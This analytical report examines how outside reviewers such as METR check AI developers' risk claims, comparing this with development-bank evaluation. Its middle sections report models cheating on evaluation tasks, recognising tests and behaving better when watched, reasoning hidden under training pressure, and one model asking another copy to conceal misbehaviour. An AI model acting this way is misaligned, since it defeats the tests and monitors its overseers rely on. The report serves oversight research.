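METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports, both about sabotage. In these reports, sabotage means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting weaknesses in code or distorting the results of safety research. METR's October 2025 review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its March 2026 review covered Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" both times.

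For the first review, Anthropic argued that its models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes more than two months of questions and revisions. The reviewers received the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's misalignment tests, and a draft of an internal review. They also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that METR could see the model's full reasoning.

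One of Anthropic's answers appears to have been wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. If a developer penalises a model during training for what it writes there, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Anthropic initially told METR that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

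This is the best example so far of a document review uncovering a factual error. The information already existed inside Anthropic, so the reviewers did not need to run a test; their question gave someone a reason to look for it. METR said the follow-up had helped the company notice an internal miscommunication. The correction also mattered to Anthropic's argument, which used readable reasoning as evidence that its models were not hiding dangerous aims.

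An earlier draft of the October review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the drop is not an exact count of the problems Anthropic fixed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out a model that recognised tests and behaved better during them.

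That problem returned in March 2026. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests' artificial scenarios. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although its methods for detecting cheating differed between the two models.

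The reviewers asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers resolved some criticisms. For instance, they learned that an automated scan for bad incentives in Anthropic's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, but Anthropic had done a basic human check of those tasks, which greatly reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on hidden sabotage and said the model was probably less capable than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

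Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR again published two versions of the review. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from the second version. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had concentrated on dangerous aims arising from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, although such aims might also arise at other stages. For the second, METR had said that the company should state more precisely which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, so that someone could test for them.

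This report also used the survey of 16 staff as evidence, giving the result as "0 of 16". In March, METR called this wording somewhat overstated and rated it a minor issue. It wrote that all five people who first gave other answers had changed them to negative ones after the follow-up. The May review corrected this, because one of the five had never directly answered. A review can therefore repeat a developer's mistake even when the reviewers already doubt the evidence and have asked many questions about it.

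METR agreed with the overall rating in March as well, but again relied partly on hindsight. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

### Advice on OpenAI's experiments

METR's work for OpenAI in 2025 was narrower and came earlier in the process. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot take such a model back or stop people from removing its safeguards. Before release, OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking under the company's safety rules.

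METR (2025) reviewed the method for these experiments, using a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss. OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. If a new model beat the experts on ProtocolQA too, OpenAI would have less reason to keep it below "High". METR asked for further checks, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test, because the earlier version had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-120b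 on laboratory instructions with deliberate errors, so that the experiment would come closer to showing the model's full potential.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while the numbers in METR's summary add up to eight. The difference may be the urgent recommendation that OpenAI state clear criteria for "High", which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes the decision through "a holistic process", considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

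METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better, but could not check whether a given result should count as "High". Without a published scale like the World Bank's, an outsider who agrees that a test was well designed still cannot tell whether the developer applied its own standard.

| Review | Developer's claim or question | What METR saw | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sabotage, October 2025 | Risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure on the model's reasoning |
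| OpenAI gpt-oss, October 2025 | Could malicious retraining make the model reach "High"? | Draft method, description of training data, transcripts from o4-mini | OpenAI improved its experiments but kept its thresholds private |
| Anthropic sabotage, March 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic revised its argument, and METR dropped eight issues |
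| Anthropic automated research, May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models is very low | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some internal monitoring results | METR dropped two issues in expectation of corrected wording |

The gpt-oss review affected experiments that OpenAI ran before release, whereas Anthropic had already released the models in the other three cases. It was also the only one of the four reviews in which METR did not give a verdict on the developer's conclusion. An early reviewer can improve the tests, but without a verdict, the public has to rely on the developer's interpretation of the results.

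### When Anthropic has to seek a review

Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and wants reviewers' judgements to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own staff. Its policy covers the three topics of METR's tests. It also requires reviewers to recommend ways of reducing risk and assess whether the company's redactions to the report were justified. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The review of the automated-research section took about nine weeks from its official start to publication.

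The policy requires an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders could not judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own rating therefore helps determine whether a review is required. If the company underestimated a model's research abilities, as METR feared Anthropic's survey might lead it to do, the policy might not require the review that could catch the mistake.

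Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review whatever the model's abilities. The blogger thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Anthropic has sometimes done more than the rule requires. For the May review, it gave METR non-public material even though it had judged that its models did not meet the threshold.

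### Good faith

All of this depends on the developer answering honestly. In the October 2025 review, METR tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. That person's account did not substantially contradict the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another.

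METR acknowledged this weakness when it published the October review. It said it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". It expected verification to become more important over time.

Some of METR's findings depended less than others on the developer's honesty. Anyone can see from the published argument that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration of research. But METR learned about the missing survey answer, the pressure on the model's reasoning and the failed scans because Anthropic disclosed them. A developer that wanted a better grade could have withheld all three, and METR's reviewers would have had no raw survey responses or training records to find them in.

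## Independent testing and access to internal data

In independent testing, an outside body uses its own methods to measure a model or analyse a developer's raw internal data. This is the closest equivalent in AI to a field evaluation of a development project. It can reveal errors that a reviewer would miss by reading only the developer's report, even when the report is honest and well argued. Suppose a company gives a model 100 difficult tasks, reports truthfully that the model failed nearly all of them, and concludes that it lacks a dangerous ability. A reviewer who reads the report will find that the evidence supports the claim, but an outsider who gives the same model better tools and more time may find that it succeeds.

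New measurements can also support a claim that the developer has defended poorly. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research, partly because METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 supported it. Six months later, METR published measurements that made a newer Anthropic claim about automated research seem less well supported.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

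Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of two matters because doubling the previous rate of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the previous rate means the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. She works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic.

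Anthropic invited METR to look into the August claim, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

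For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models; figures on computing power, headcount and the efficiency of its training methods; staff surveys; and records of how much code people wrote and how much they used AI agents. METR also conducted about fifteen interviews. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best met often with METR's team and helped with the data and analysis.

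METR's review had limits. Anthropic declined a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It saw sample tasks and the answers Anthropic used for grading, but did not rerun the tests. METR therefore relied mostly on Anthropic's measurements, although it chose the method of analysis.

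In September, METR had taken a different approach to the same subject by testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The team had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Tests like these can show what a model does with a research problem, but METR needed the internal data to judge how fast the whole company was moving.

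### How METR measured the pace

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI to combine the results of many tests. A single test is of little use for tracking progress over several years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. The index puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so analysts can compare models from different years and draw a trend line through their scores.

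METR compared the slope of that line before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period. At that rate, twelve months bring about as much progress as 23 months did before:

12 × 1.9 = 22.8

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, not the analysts' decisions about which models to include. Their assumption about task difficulty affects the estimate more. With other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

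| Calculation | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in the scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The estimated increase in growth also depends on the date at which the trend line bends. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, gives an example from an earlier version of Anthropic's own analysis. If the line bends at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or more than four times. The second calculation relies on the two months between Opus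 4.6 and a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so one good result nearly determines the answer.

METR was in a better position because it had scores for three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Their training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the jump at Mythos Preview had been a one-off, these models should have returned to the old trend. They stayed on the faster trend instead, which makes a lasting change more likely.

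The lower figure for all developers is harder to explain. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, so that some of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than other companies did. METR also thought that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

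The index also covers only what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, contrast these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Deciding which research project to drop, for example, is messier than fixing a program so that it passes a test. If models are improving mainly at well-specified tasks, the 1.9 figure overstates how fast they are becoming useful. METR also saw reasons to think the figure could understate this, including signs that the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

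Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a figure of about two, though some disagreed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR is unlikely to have simply found what it was looking for.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute (the computing power used to train models). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

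The most dramatic evidence came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

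A simple case shows why. Suppose a researcher needs two days to program an experiment, which then runs for eight days. If AI makes the programming twelve times faster, the total falls from 10 days to about 8.2:

10 ÷ (2/12 + 8) ≈ 1.2

A twelvefold gain for the researcher speeds up the experiment by only about a fifth. The benefit could be larger if the researcher uses the spare time to run other experiments. One interviewee said that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now tried far more of them. The extra experiments also need computing power, though, and many will fail.

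### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but left METR's main conclusions intact. METR could list in general terms what it had seen but could not describe in detail, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how much the training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

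The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. A reader can still follow the argument from the index to the figure of 1.9 and object to its assumptions. Readers have much less to assess for the 80%, since most of METR's reasoning for it is missing. The same is true of METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, which readers cannot see.

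This matters more because the hidden evidence was unclear. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another competent team might have reached a different number from the same material. METR accepted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

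Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible and both apply to the same passages, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the redaction served safety and how much protected the business.

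### Whether METR contradicted Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Six weeks later, METR reported a pace about twice the earlier rate. The two findings are compatible because they address different questions.

| | Opus 5.5 system card | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | The pace as of October 2026 |
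| Question | Has AI caused a sustained twofold acceleration? | How fast is progress, whatever the cause? |
| Answer | No | About twofold, with high uncertainty |
| Role of AI | Part of the claim | A separate guess of about 80% |

The difference in the question is enough to reconcile the two answers. Suppose progress has exactly doubled, so that the extra pace equals the whole of the old one, and that AI supplied 80% of the extra:

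1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

By this simple calculation, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.8 times the old one. METR's estimate of a doubling and Anthropic's denial that AI had caused a doubling would then both be correct. thezvi adds that the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, well within METR's range.

The data differ as well. A system card for another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The last of these finished training in September or October, around the time the Opus 5.5 card came out or later, so what Anthropic reported may have been correct in September but outdated by November.

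METR and Anthropic's policy also use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had an especially productive stretch before AI began to help, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's. It would be higher if AI was already speeding up research during METR's baseline period.

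METR's work challenges the August *Risk Report* more directly. The public version said the factor was below two. The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company could plausibly exceed two overall. By METR's calculation, one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was true of that figure, but it didn't show readers how close the company was to its own threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

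In its review of that report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is great. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans, by the time the threshold is crossed, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

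Cotra went further than METR's review and concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale, filed the same week, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two. Under the policy, however, Anthropic can meet the threshold without proof of a doubling, as long as it expects one and AI is a plausible cause.

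McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy. Readers could compare that analysis with METR's only if Anthropic stated which models it counted, which earlier period it used as the baseline and how it separated AI's contribution from other causes.

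### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got results that differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored cheating. The test consists of over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

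The measure assumes that a model either solves a task or fails, but GPT-5.6 Sol often did neither. It exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the instructions ruled out, for example to find the expected answer instead of working it out. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
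|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The way METR scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon even when the model's behavior is the same. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a programmer 20 hours, and it solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is much longer. If METR discards the five tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is three out of five, or 60%.

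METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement, and each has a different flaw. The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, is sensible for deciding whether a model did what it was told. But it can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting these attempts as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. It also gives a result of nearly seven working weeks, most of which is extrapolation because the tasks last a day at most.

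Excluding the cheating attempts, though it seems fairer, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a strong model. As a result, the interval is very wide, and its upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining attempts are also not a random sample, since the model may have cheated most often on the tasks it found hardest.

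METR added that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure may depend partly on how METR phrased its tasks. A reader who saw only that figure would place GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and would not know that another scoring rule put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead.

METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. METR's own measurement had failed to give a usable answer, so it based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

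### The final version of GPT-5.5

Testers can also get a clear result about a version of the system that the public will never use. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute examined the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for harm. It found a weakness but could not properly test the final version.

A document review could hardly have produced the first finding, because a developer can describe its safeguards accurately and truthfully report that its own staff failed to get past them. A single success by an outsider shows that the protection was incomplete, even if many earlier attempts failed.

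A repair is harder to confirm. If OpenAI blocked everything the testers tried, the institute's original attempts would fail, but a skilled attacker would try something else. Only a new round of testing could show how much harder a successful attack had become. Without one, the public knows that an earlier version had a weakness, but the institute's result can't show whether it survived in the released version, so the public has to rely on the developer's word.

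METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

AI developers often change a model or its safeguards up to the day of release, sometimes because of what the testers found, so the test results may not apply to the released version. Evaluators of development projects rarely have this problem, because a finished road, for example, stays much the same between the inspection and the report. An AI developer could finish the changes first and then give the testers time to repeat their work, but this would delay the release.

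### When a model recognises the test

Outside testers depend on the model behaving in the test as it would in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR reason to doubt this, because it showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. Suppose a model would misbehave in one out of 50 ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave about twice, compared with 20 times in 1,000 ordinary tasks:

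1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2

More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it usually detects that it is being observed.

METR was nevertheless reassured by some of what it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents during internal use, which the company shared with METR. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as a model that systematically sought power or pretended to share its developer's aims.

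That inference is reasonable but incomplete. Monitors catch the incidents that were not well hidden, and these are weak evidence of how many others went unnoticed. One of the incidents involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR acknowledged the problem, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. As with a narrow rating gap at a development bank, fewer visible problems could mean improvement or better concealment.

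METR has since recommended studying a developer's internal incidents directly and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse ones. These incidents show how the model behaves in real work, where there are fewer signs of a test. Studying them requires the developer to hand over the records.

### When the tasks are too easy

If a model passes every task, the testers learn only that its limit is above the hardest one. This is now a practical problem because the time horizon has grown so quickly, and METR's longest tasks take about a day. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

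Harder tasks are expensive to create. To establish that a task takes a person 270 hours, someone must either pay a skilled programmer for nearly seven weeks or estimate the time, and METR would need many such tasks to compute a horizon. Longer tasks also tend to be less well specified, which makes them harder to grade. A shortage of hard tests also affects the work on Anthropic's pace of development. Models now score near the top of many tests in the company's index, so the differences it shows between new models depend on the few hard tests left.

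A tester could respond by giving only a lower bound, such as "at least a day". This would be honest and sometimes enough, but it would do little to support a claim that a model falls short of a dangerous level, because ruling out an ability requires an upper bound.

### Answers that only the developer can give

Outside testers cannot see some of the facts that affect how to read a test result. For this reason, in 2025 METR used a checklist of assurances from OpenAI alongside its own tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from a METR questionnaire, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and access to a version it called "railfree".

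Testers need assurances from the developer about how a model was trained, because the model's written reasoning is weak evidence of harmless aims if it was penalised in training for writing down bad intentions. METR counted OpenAI's restraint in using such penalties among the company's good safety practices. It could not confirm that restraint by testing the finished model, because a model that never had bad intentions and one that had learned not to mention them could write the same reasoning.

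A false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, as Anthropic's 2025 answer about this kind of training pressure appears to have been. Such a mistake can undermine a whole series of tests without changing any scores.

Testers could check the answers against training records, interview the staff who ran the training, or ask for the logs behind incidents a company reports. These checks require more than access to a model. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

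## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints and pays the reviewer, who chooses what to review, who controls access to the evidence, who can change the report or block its publication, and what the reviewer loses by an adverse finding. A reviewer that refuses an AI developer's money may still depend on the developer for most of the evidence, and the developer can withdraw access to its internal systems after granting it.

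A reviewer can have some of these protections and lack others. Suppose a government employs a factory inspector for life, but the factory's owner decides which rooms the inspector may enter. The inspector can criticize the factory without risking the job, but will seldom see any problems to report. A consultant who can enter every room, but whose contract the owner can end tomorrow, will see more problems but may be less willing to report them.

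### The development banks' shared standards

In 1996 a task force on the multilateral development banks recommended that heads of evaluation be free to send final reports to the president and the board without clearance from anyone outside their unit. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Good Practice Standards on Independence of International Financial Institutions' Central Evaluation Departments* (2010) set out a fuller set of rules.

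Under these rules, the bank's board appoints the head of the evaluation unit, though managers may sit on the search committee. Only the board can dismiss the head, and only for reasons of performance or conduct. The board also assesses the head's work, although the bank's president may offer an opinion. When the term ends, the head cannot take a staff job anywhere in the bank, so no manager can promise one.

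The unit plans its own work, and the board approves its budget. Managers can comment on the plan but do not control it. During an evaluation, the unit can see the bank's records, question its staff, visit project sites and talk to borrowers. Managers normally comment on a report before it goes to the board, but they cannot hold it back or restrict what it covers. The unit then tracks whether they act on its recommendations.

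The rules for the unit's other staff are looser. Evaluators may later move to another part of the bank, where they could work for a manager whose project they rated poorly. The Evaluation Cooperation Group tries to limit this risk without banning such moves. Evaluators may not judge projects they were once responsible for, each unit needs a policy on staff who are seeking a job elsewhere in the bank, and the bank should make sure that critical findings do not harm an evaluator's career. A ban would protect evaluators' judgement better, but fewer people who know how to run a project might then agree to become evaluators.

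Two exceptions apply when a bank lends to private companies. The bank may keep evaluators away from a client if contact could damage the bank's financial interests or increase the risk of a lawsuit. It should then publish the number of such cases, so that readers know how much the evaluators could not examine. The bank may also decide not to publish individual evaluations of these projects, in order to protect clients' secrets, encourage candour and avoid harm to its credit rating. The board can still read those evaluations.

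The Evaluation Cooperation Group, which wrote these rules, consists of the heads of the evaluation units, who stood to benefit from secure jobs and budgets that managers could not cut. But the group also wrote that "independence does not mean isolation" and that evaluators should be as open to scrutiny as the rest of the bank.

Independence also depends on how a reviewer's position looks from outside. The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office cites a test that a reviewer fails if a reasonable third party, knowing all the relevant facts and safeguards, would conclude that the reviewer's objectivity had suffered. The office also warns evaluators against becoming so detached that they avoid the staff and managers whose work they assess.

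### The World Bank's evaluators under review

In an external review published by the World Bank Group (2015), a panel of three found that the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) met the accepted criteria for independence because it reported to the board, avoided conflicts of interest and was protected from outside interference. But IEG had helped to create those criteria. It had led the effort to set up the Evaluation Cooperation Group, whose members are heads of evaluation, and it published that group's *Template for Assessing the Independence of Evaluation Organizations* (2014), which breaks independence down into indicators.

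The panel's main worry about IEG's structure was that the board could give IEG's head a second five-year term. Board members also ask IEG for particular studies, so a head who wanted to stay had a reason to please them. In 2015 the heads of evaluation at the African and Inter-American development banks could also serve ten years, while the Asian Development Bank and the International Monetary Fund already had single terms. The World Bank switched to a single six-year term for IEG's head in 2018.

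This solved only part of the problem, because the board approves the Bank's loans and may not always welcome news that they failed. The board also influences what IEG has time to study. Although IEG can plan its own work, repeated requests from the board can leave it little room to choose. In a review published by the World Bank Group (2022), a second panel found that the board had increasingly asked for quick assessments of programmes that had only just begun, including the Bank's response to the pandemic. The panel could not establish whether IEG had the staff and methods for this work, which competed with slower studies for the same budget. The 2015 panel had wanted IEG to be able to refuse some of the board's requests, and the board's committee on evaluation to support it when it did.

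Both panels also thought that evaluators could be too distant. In 2015 many interviewees described IEG's independence as isolation, with tense and formal relations between evaluators and staff. IEG was producing more than 440 documents a year, totaling about 32,000 pages, but the World Bank Group's panel found that staff were not using them to learn.

By 2022 the evaluators were working more closely with the people they evaluated. They consulted the Bank's country directors at the start of each country study, and these studies no longer contained ratings or recommendations. Most of the directors the panel interviewed found the new approach useful. This is weak evidence that the studies had improved, because a director may also prefer a study without ratings. In IEG's own surveys, which had few respondents, a growing majority of staff did not find its results useful for designing projects.

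Relations with the International Finance Corporation remained poor. Its staff disputed IEG's methods, and many regarded self-evaluation as something they did at IEG's request. Between fiscal 2017 and 2021, IEG found the performance of more than half of the corporation's projects unsatisfactory. Senior managers from both sides set up working groups to settle some of the disagreements, but ended the effort without significant progress, according to the World Bank Group's panel.

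This dispute shows that a formal structure can protect a reviewer's control over its work. IEG continued to choose the sample of investments and rate them even though the corporation objected to the process. The corporation might have chosen another reviewer, or gone without one, if it had been free to.

Some of the people who reviewed IEG had also held senior roles at the World Bank Group. Jörg Frieden, on the 2022 panel, had sat on the Group's board and chaired its budget committee, and Ravi Kanbur had been on the Bank's senior staff. Andrei Bougrov, on the 2015 panel, had represented Russia on the board. Their experience helped them understand a complicated organisation, but it also gave them ties to the people they were assessing. Both panels still criticised the committee that had commissioned them.

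### Whether structure changes the findings

Formal rules are easy to check, but they matter only if they affect what evaluators do. Eckhard and Jankauskas (2019), in *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, identify four sources of influence: power over the agenda, control of staff and budgets, access to the results, and access to the evaluators themselves. They measure these for both member states and the organisations' own administrations. On this view, an evaluation office can be free of management's influence but still be influenced by governments.

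The later work tests whether such influence affects what evaluators write. *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations* (Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, 2024) starts from the idea that officials who can influence an evaluation may use it to make their work look better. According to the University of Konstanz's *The Politics of Evaluation in International Organizations*, the wider research project combined more than 70 interviews at 19 organisations with a database of 2,000 evaluation reports.

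Jankauskas and Eckhard conclude in their book that politics shapes the control and design of evaluation systems and, "to a lesser extent", the content of the reports. That is plausible, because anyone who can choose what is evaluated has less need to alter the report. For example, a manager who steers an evaluator towards a successful road programme and away from a failing one can let the evaluator write freely about the successful one.

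Bias in the reports themselves is hard to measure. Suppose 70% of the judgements in reports from project departments are positive, compared with 60% in reports from a central evaluation unit. The departments may rate their own work too generously, or they may have evaluated better projects. To rule out the second explanation, a researcher would have to compare two evaluations of the same project.

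The development banks' rating gap comes from this kind of comparison, so differences between projects cannot explain it. But the validators' position may not explain the whole gap, because validators also apply stricter rules about evidence and know less about the projects.

### Veto, redaction and silent exit

METR lacks most of the protections in the banks' standards. It takes no payment from AI companies, but ETV Bharat reports that it uses their free computing credits for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew its credits would therefore affect METR's other work too.

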